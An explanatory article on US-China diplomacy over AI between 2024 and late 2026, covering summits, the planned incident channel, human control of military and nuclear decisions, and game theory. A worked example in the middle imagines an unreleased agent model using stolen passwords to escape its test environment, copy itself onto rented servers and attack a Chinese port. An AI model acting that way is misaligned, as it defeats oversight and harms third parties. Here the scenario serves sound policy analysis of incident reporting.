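# US-China diplomacy on AI: can rivals agree on shared rules?

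## The two governments and what each wants from AI talks

US-China diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI) is the two leading AI powers' attempt to manage the technology's dangers together while competing for its benefits. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, which led to the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September 2026 they announced a standing dialogue and a planned direct line, the incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI incident.

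It is unclear whether the United States and China can go further. A shared AI rule could range from an agreement to keep talking to a binding limit on what developers build. The two governments are negotiating during a pause in a tariff war, while American limits on chip sales to China remain in force. Each government treats a lead in AI as a source of national power.

### Frontier models and the case for rules

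The talks mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains such a model once, on a very large body of text and code, and customers then apply it to almost any task, including programming, research, translation and planning. Many of the 2026 models also work as agents, pursuing a goal through a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision.

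Nearly all of these models come from the United States and China. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI follow some months behind. The gap can look smaller on a public ranking. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on such a ranking. With that lead, users comparing two answers blind prefer the American model about 55% of the time. But the ranking measures how much people like the answers, and is a poor guide to who leads in hacking or weapons research.

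Governments worry about these models because the same skill can be used for defence and attack. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of the world's websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). No mass attacks had followed by late October. Such a flaw exposes both Chinese and American sites, whichever country's model finds it.

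A similar fear had already changed the diplomacy in the spring, after Anthropic gave a small group of users access to Mythos, a model highly capable at cyberattack and defence. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said that Beijing first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but then began to worry that American firms would build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems open to attack. In the same forum, Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, said Mythos had heightened worries in both capitals, including about biological weapons and loss of control (an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop).

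AI mistakes are a separate danger. Huxiu, citing a CNN report of 18 September 2026, describes how an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the incident channel, although American and Chinese negotiators met in New York two days after the story was published.

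### Who decides

Trump sets the US position, and the Treasury runs the talks. Reuters reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead them, according to Asia Times (2026). The Treasury manages much of the economic relationship with China, and in September Bessent negotiated alongside Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. The department does not regulate AI or license chips.

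The Commerce Department runs export controls, the US policy that China cares about most. These are government limits on selling listed goods or technology, such as advanced chips, to foreign buyers. The department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down, saying that officials were all following the president's instructions. As the American lead, Bessent can therefore offer China an exchange of testing methods, but he depends on the Commerce Department, and ultimately on Trump, for anything involving chips.

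Congress does not take part in the talks, but it limits what they can produce. It gave the Commerce Department its current powers over exports in a 2018 law and can pass another to tighten limits on chip exports. A formal treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Trump can make agreements short of a treaty on his own authority, but a later president can drop many of them just as easily.

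In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi makes the main decisions and the ministries carry them out. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the economic talks with Washington. A commerce ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first AI session took place within those talks and that follow-up would use the same channel. The foreign ministry, under Wang Yi, publishes the official account of what the leaders agreed and explains its wording. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, is involved in domestic AI policy. Huxiu noted that in late September Beijing had still not said publicly which body would answer the incident channel.

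Chinese officials are divided too. Lee says security hawks want to use American chips only briefly, until Chinese chips can replace them, while officials who put fast development first would buy more American ones. She suggests watching how many American chips Beijing lets its companies import, since that will show which camp is ahead.

### The American position

The administration relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The two governments could one day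 compare auditors and written standards, but for now the companies' commitments are not legally binding.

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. This usage easily misleads, because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Trump adopted the term after posting about his dislike of the word AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The US therefore calls the new talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term. But the Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach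 eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the talks an "AI Dialogue".

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he acknowledged that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has called AI a race whose winner "is probably going to win", and Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China came first, as quoted in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

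Washington's aims for the talks are accordingly narrow. In a New York speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and have a way of raising the alarm. These aims leave American companies free to build what they like. Washington also has a complaint about distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Bessent said in July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese developers had built their models on American ones this way. Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the September agenda.

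### The Chinese position

China already regulates AI by law. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion have had to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. On 3 November 2026, China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

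Abroad, Beijing asks for common rules and a leading role in writing them. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and his government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing countries. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, he asked for coordination against safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

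Some of this is ordinary diplomacy. A country slightly behind at the frontier gives up less by accepting limits there, and calling for rules appeals to governments that fear depending on American companies. But concern about safety also appears in domestic writing, where foreign approval matters less. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, ran an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves beyond human understanding, could threaten humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does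 not commit the government to anything, but it shows that the party now lets its officials read, in its own journal, an argument that many had dismissed as an American preoccupation.

China's other aims have little to do with safety. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, wrote before the September summit that the issues China truly cares about include access to technology and looser export controls, and predicted that Washington would not give way on either. Chen also suspected the US of using the talks to write global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. This suspicion matters for any future agreement because even a sensible limit on frontier models would look to Beijing like a way to freeze the American lead.

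### "Strategic stability"

The AI talks are part of a broader effort to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which Trump and Xi agreed to do in May 2026. Both governments have used the phrase ever since. "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear arms control, where it means that neither side sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis.

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, the China scholar Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that they meant different things by "strategic stability". In Washington the phrase suggests lower risk between rivals, and the White House presented it alongside aircraft orders, farm sales and new boards for trade and investment. In the much fuller Chinese reading, given by Wang Yi, stability requires the US to keep competition within "proper limits",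 respect China's political system and "core interests", and honour the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which set the terms of relations, including over Taiwan. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

The wording has since moved in Beijing's direction. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House fact sheet from May, based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese list from September reads "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The added word, "respect", stands for China's claims about Taiwan and its political system. Bessent went back to "balance and reciprocity" in November.

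Beijing also has a plainer reason to like the formula. CSIS, a Washington research institute, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Xi was trying to extend the tariff truce and to gain time while holding off new American controls. The two leaders had agreed to the truce, which suspended higher tariffs and export restrictions, in Busan in October 2025.

Bessent treats AI risks as a separate problem that the two sides can work on while competing hard everywhere else. Under Wang's definition of stability, however, a new chip restriction or an arms sale to Taiwan is itself a breach, which gives China grounds to let the AI talks slow down in response. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which will have to address that difference or avoid it. The next AI session was due in November, and as late as 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*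 (2026) still gave that month as its date.

### Dates

- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- 16 November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi meet in Lima.
- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi agree the tariff truce in Busan.
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump visits Beijing.
- 17 July 2026: Xi calls for shared AI rules in Shanghai.
- 20 September 2026: Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng meet in New York.
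- 23–25 September 2026: Xi makes a state visit to the United States.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and AI companies sign the White House accord.
- 6 November 2026: American officials and He Lifeng hold a trade call.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department tightens chip restrictions.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- 3 December 2026: The White House announces deadlines for company safety teams and auditors.
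- Mid-December 2026 (expected): Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

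## What the two governments have agreed on AI since 2024

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a communication line for AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Bessent says Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen on a human role in other military decisions. None of these agreements limits what companies in either country may build, and the two governments describe several of them differently.

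### A ladder of shared rules

Shared AI rules ask very different things of a government. From the least demanding to the most, they form a ladder with five steps:

- Agreeing to talk. Each government owes the other a meeting, and keeps its promise by turning up.
- Warning of incidents. Each government owes the other information at a bad moment, when it would often prefer to keep quiet.
- Exchanging testing practice. Each government shows the other how it checks models for dangerous abilities, before anything has gone wrong.
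- Declaring a principle. Both governments state in public how they will behave, for example that a person will always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The statement has no legal force, and each government judges for itself whether it complies.
- Accepting a binding limit. Both governments take on a legal duty not to do some specific thing, such as allowing the release of a model that has failed an agreed test.

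A principle goes further than a warning line because it concerns what a government does, not just what it tells its rival. It can still be easier to agree on, since it requires no staff or equipment and reveals no secrets. Biden and Xi declared one in 2024, almost two years before the two governments agreed to warn each other of anything.

The strength of a rule also depends on how the governments record it. A signed treaty is strongest, followed by a single text that both publish, two separate texts that roughly match, and a claim by one side that the other neither confirms nor denies. Outside the United Nations, the American and Chinese governments have so far relied on separate texts and one-sided claims for their AI agreements.

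| Where and when | What the sides accepted | Step on the ladder | Who announced it | What it obliges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, March and July 2024 | Two General Assembly resolutions on AI | Declaring a principle | The General Assembly | Nothing enforceable |
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first round of talks, with a second promised in August | Agreeing to talk | Both, separately | A second meeting, which never took place |
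| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaring a principle | Both, in matching words | Keeping a person in that decision |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Agreeing to talk | China first | A meeting, with no date |
| Washington, September 2026 | A standing dialogue | Agreeing to talk | Both, separately | Another session by the end of November |
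| Washington, September 2026 | The incident channel | Warning of incidents | Both, separately | Setting up the line, with no stated duty to use it |
| New York, 10 November 2026 | No agreement yet: Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods | Exchanging testing practice | Bessent alone | Nothing yet |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Declaring a principle | Bessent alone | Unclear |

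### Geneva, May 2024

When Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, they recognised a need for official talks on the risks and opportunities of AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) called the results modest. Sandia is a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, so it has an interest in how such talks turn out.

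The two sides issued no joint statement. In their separate summaries, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Diplomats often use "candid" when they have disagreed, as these delegations had. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

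In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi in Beijing. They agreed to arrange a second round of intergovernmental talks on AI, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* records. That round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

Disagreement over the agenda was probably the main reason the talks stalled. American officials wanted to discuss what AI systems might do, while Beijing was most concerned about its access to chips, which the American delegation in Geneva had no power to change. The Chinese delegation was also better suited to exchanging positions than to discussing how to test a model, because a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led it, although technology ministries took part. Sullivan and Wang set no date for the second round. With an American election less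 than three months away, Beijing had little reason to hurry towards a deal that the next president might drop.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments cooperated more easily at the UN General Assembly in New York, where neither had to give the other anything. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had drafted. It called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and for using AI to speed up development in poorer countries. China joined more than 120 other states as a co-sponsor. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it.

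Each government endorsed the other's priorities. The American resolution dealt mainly with how AI systems should behave, and the Chinese one with who should have access to them. The Chinese resolution called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Chinese diplomats also use when they criticise American export controls. Washington could accept the phrase because General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Neither resolution covered military uses of AI.

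The exchange shows that the two governments can agree on general language when it requires little of them. It gives less evidence of whether they would accept a rule specific enough for a company or an army to break.

### Lima: human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest principle so far came from Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both accounts added that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The matching wording in separately published accounts suggests that officials had agreed on it beforehand.

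The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the leader's decision to use them. Before that decision, satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack, officers judge whether the signs are real, and advisers prepare options. Afterward, crews carry out the order. If an AI system mistook a radar trace for an incoming missile and generated a warning that a president had ten minutes to respond, the president might order a launch. That launch would comply with the statement because a human made the decision, even though the AI system's mistake caused it.

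American policy already went further than the Lima statement. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The statement therefore required no change in Washington. It was valuable to the Americans because Xi had accepted the principle too, four months after China suspended arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

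To go further, the two governments would have to decide where AI may be used in the steps leading up to a decision to use nuclear weapons. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and argues that the two sides should also weigh AI's possible benefits. It proposes that they identify red lines both can accept. A red line might, for example, allow software to sort satellite images but forbid it to issue an attack warning that no officer has checked. Neither government has publicly proposed anything so specific to the other.

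### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's return to office interrupted the official talks for more than a year and a half. In Busan in October 2025, Xi mentioned AI as a possible area of cooperation, but it did not return to the diplomatic agenda until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented that summit as guidance for relations over "the next three years and beyond", a period that covers the rest of Trump's term. The White House focused on trade deals in its fact sheet of 17 May. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the AI dialogue in reply to a question at a daily briefing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it. He did not give a date or an agenda, or say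 which ministry would take part.

Bessent instead spoke of a "protocol" on AI and non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. A protocol is normally a written set of procedures, so the word implied a stronger commitment than a dialogue, which is a series of meetings. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists is a promising subject for agreement, since neither government gains if a small group learns to build a biological weapon. But the AI clauses the governments published in September contain no protocol and do not mention non-state actors.

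### Washington, September 2026

In early September, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that officials were preparing the first talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. But when Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, they held economic consultations on trade as well as talks on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI talks in a single sentence at the end: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent used the meetings to press for the incident channel.

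Xi arrived in Washington three days later. At the White House he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. What they could both accept was short. The American version appeared in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes its AI clause in full. The Chinese version is the seventh item on the list of eight results published by Xinhua. The two differ in a few places:

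| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
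| Incident channel | The countries "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | The countries "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

The close agreement between the two texts suggests that the negotiators worked from a common draft. For now both texts cover the same incidents under different names, but a later administration that returned to the usual, narrower meaning of "super intelligence" could argue that "SI incidents" excludes accidents with ordinary AI.

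Both texts commit the governments to very little of substance, since they can "exchange views" without having to decide anything. The phrase "risks and benefits" also lets each side pursue its own agenda. Chinese officials, for example, can raise access to technology as one of the benefits. The Chinese text is more exact about timing, however, and any fixed date improves on the open-ended promise of August 2024.

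The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua lists this in a closing paragraph, apart from the AI item, and does not say whether the two lines would be connected. They could easily overlap, since an AI-guided drone crashing into a ship in the South China Sea, for example, would be both a military crisis and an AI incident.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and the main tariff result was a two-month extension of the truce. In the same article, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a reasonable hope for the AI dialogue if the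 meetings take place, since the dialogue depends more on technical staff meeting often than on presidents.

### The November session and the exchange of tests

Public reports do not confirm whether the November session took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Xinhua's account of the Trump-Xi meeting on 19 November does not mention a session, and Caixin still described it as upcoming on 24 November. No list of participants is publicly known.

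Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen, where Bessent accompanied Trump, as the promised exchange. They may also have met quietly or missed the date. A missed session would be a bad sign, because meeting is the least demanding kind of promise and the governments already failed to hold a second round after Geneva. But with another summit due in mid-December, a delay of a few weeks would matter much less than a cancellation.

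The session was also supposed to cover the exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants. The Straits Times quotes him as expecting an exchange, but the September texts do not mention one.

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask it for help with the difficult steps and have experts grade the answers. Two governments could safely compare general methods, such as how many attempts to allow, who grades the answers, and what result should delay a release. Sharing the questions themselves would be much harder, because they show which steps a government's own scientists consider most difficult. Sharing tests of hacking ability raises a similar problem, since a good test may contain a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

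Each side would also have to trust how the other used the results. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that results from a common test would be used in another such report. Starting with methods alone would avoid most of these difficulties and still help each side catch dangers it might otherwise miss.

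### Shenzhen: military decisions

The newest agreement is also the least clear. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, AsiaOne reported. The summit brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

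Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent at greater length, and the quotation contains two different rules. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first rule would cover even routine choices, such as which radar contact a ship's computer tracks first. Both navies already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly, and a strict version of this rule could restrict the use of AI in such systems. The second rule would not affect them and would apply only to actions such as a missile strike on another country. Later in the same interview, Bessent also referred to a "major military operation", so he probably meant the narrower rule.

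The word "involved" is also vague. Suppose a commander sends a hundred drones to find and destroy air defences. A person could approve every strike, watch the operation with the power to call it off, or only choose the area and type of target before launch. Each arrangement involves a human, but in the last one the drones select the individual targets. Armies disagree on this point, and a shared rule that does not settle it would permit almost everything either military now plans.

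China's official account does not include the agreement. Xinhua presents the call to keep AI under human control as Xi's own view and does not mention the military. Xi had made a very similar appeal at the White House in September, so his repeating it in November is weak evidence of a new understanding. Xinhua does report agreement on the action plan for the wider relationship. Its summary of Trump's remarks covers the state of relations and Taiwan, but not AI.

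Beijing does not appear to have confirmed or denied Bessent's account since then. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The public record is consistent with Xi having agreed in conversation to something his officials chose not to publish, but also with Bessent having turned a general remark about human control into a more definite commitment.

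For now, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima statement, even though it covers far more. If it holds, it would also cover Lima's subject, since a nuclear launch is a major military action. The Miami summit offers an early test. A matching sentence in the American and Chinese accounts would give the understanding the same standing as the Lima statement, and Xi would give up little by agreeing to one if he meant what Bessent reported.

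### A worked example: a model gets loose

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but the governments still have to design much of it. Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model on a Friday evening. The model, working as an agent, uses stolen passwords to leave its test environment and starts running copies of itself on rented servers in several countries. Some of the copies break into the network of a Chinese port. In China, where it is already Saturday morning, engineers see an attack coming from American addresses and cannot tell whether it is a runaway model or an American intelligence operation.

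A quick and believable warning from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake, but someone must first decide whether the event qualifies. The September texts refer only to "incidents". EconoTimes reports that Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models, but it found no public threshold for an alert. If a serious incident requires deaths or heavy damage, the escape would not count until the port stopped working. Washington should call earlier, before the copies reach China, if any loss of control over a frontier model counts.

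The United States and China both belong to a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents that shows how a threshold can be written down. It requires a member to notify other countries "forthwith" of an accident whose radioactive release could affect safety across a border, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. AI has no equivalent of a radiation reading, but the governments could list examples of incidents that must be reported, such as a model copying itself to outside computers without permission.

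Bessent's reference to a country's own models leaves it unclear whether China would owe a warning if criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack American hospitals. Beijing might know nothing about the attack, and the model's developer would no longer control the copy.

The company would probably know about the escape before the government did, so how quickly one government could warn the other would depend on its domestic reporting rules. If the company spent the weekend trying to fix the problem itself before reporting it, Washington could keep its promise and still not notify Beijing until Monday.

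Public statements do not name the staff who would make or answer the call on either side. The Treasury leads the dialogue but does not normally handle computer emergencies at night. Whoever answers would need to understand the technical message and be able to reach both a minister and the engineers at the port.

Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 was a teletype. It carried written messages to prevent misunderstandings of spoken words, and its operators tested it every hour. An AI line would also benefit from written messages and regular tests, and the tests would at least show that someone is there to receive a message.

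Even a well-staffed line does not guarantee an answer. In February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused the call. The AI texts do not oblige either government to reply, investigate, or delay retaliating while it checks the story. In the port example, Washington could send its warning and go the whole weekend without knowing whether anyone in Beijing believed it.

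Deciding what to include in the warning would also be difficult. Chinese engineers would need to know which flaws the model was exploiting to protect the port, but the same details could help Chinese intelligence break into American networks with those flaws. If the accident happened in a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would face a similar choice, and would also worry that Washington might treat the admission as a reason to tighten chip restrictions. If both governments promised not to exploit the contents of a warning, they would be more willing to send one, though neither could be sure that the other was keeping its promise.

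In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue on AI incidents so that officials can work through such questions before an emergency. The proposal draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren believe such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. Officials could use the meetings to rehearse a case like the escaped model, agree on a form for the first message, and set a deadline for acknowledging it.

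The maritime talks are an encouraging but imperfect precedent. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. If an AI incident happened during such a break, the two governments would have a communication line but no recent practice in using it.

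## What zero-sum and positive-sum mean, with a worked example

In the port example, a warning from Washington would help the United States by preventing a mistaken retaliation and help China by protecting the port. An official who cared only about American safety would send it, but one who also counted every Chinese gain as an American loss might hesitate. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can quantify the difference between these two officials and show how large it must be before cooperation fails.

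### Zero-sum, positive-sum and mixed-motive games

A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values that outcome.

In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses, so their payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Poker between two people is zero-sum in money. The players have nothing to negotiate, because any change that helps one hurts the other by the same amount.

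A situation is positive-sum if at least one outcome leaves both sides better off than they would be without cooperation. The two sides can still have a great deal of conflict. The buyer and seller of a house both gain from the sale, but every extra dollar on the price goes from the buyer to the seller. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game, meaning that the sides share some interests and conflict on others.

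People who call the AI relationship zero-sum often mean only that the competition is fierce or the stakes are high. The Cold War was fierce and high-stakes, but it was a mixed-motive game because Washington and Moscow each preferred peace to a nuclear exchange. A positive-sum situation does not guarantee cooperation, since both sides can see a better outcome and still fail to reach it.

### Payoffs, beliefs and words

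Arguments about whether AI is zero-sum often run together the actual payoffs, what leaders believe them to be, and how officials talk.

The payoffs depend on actual consequences. An escaped model that damaged Chinese ports and American hospitals would hurt both countries, whether or not their leaders had recognized the danger. Beliefs can change while the consequences stay the same, as in Lee's account of Mythos, where Chinese officials first suspected hype and later feared the model. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of a pause on superintelligence, points out that governments act on payoffs as they perceive them. Two governments that each wrongly expect the other to exploit any restraint will both race, and each will then take the other's racing as proof that it was right.

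Official language is a poor guide to whether US-China competition over AI is zero-sum or positive-sum. In July 2025, Trump declared that America had started the AI race and would win it (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). That December he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee, which seems inconsistent with trying to win a race. Under Biden, officials sounded less competitive than their policy was. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a journalist's account of private conversations with his senior officials. They did talk about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private they said bluntly that every move aimed to keep China from getting ahead. Chinese talk of "win-win" cooperation is equally weak evidence, because a government can use the phrase while working to replace every American chip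 it buys.

The profit a government will give up to hold its rival back is more revealing. A country that turns down a profitable sale because the buyer would gain too much evidently counts the buyer's gain as a loss to itself.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two games dominate the debate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, which comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather share the stag, but will go after a rabbit if he thinks the others will.

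The games differ in how each side ranks four outcomes. "Defecting" means breaking the agreement or refusing to make one. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

| Game | Each side's ranking, from best to worst | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both cooperate; defect alone; both defect; cooperate alone | Both cooperate, or both defect |
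| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect alone; both cooperate; both defect; cooperate alone | Both defect |
| Chicken | Defect alone; both cooperate; cooperate alone; both defect | One defects and the other gives way |
| Deadlock | Defect alone; both defect; both cooperate; cooperate alone | Both defect |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are both positive-sum, and they differ only in how each side ranks its top two outcomes. In a stag hunt, a government that becomes certain of its rival's cooperation will cooperate too, so inspections and regular meetings may be enough. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same certainty makes defecting more attractive, so cooperation requires some penalty for cheating. In deadlock, there is nothing to negotiate because both sides prefer the race to the agreement.

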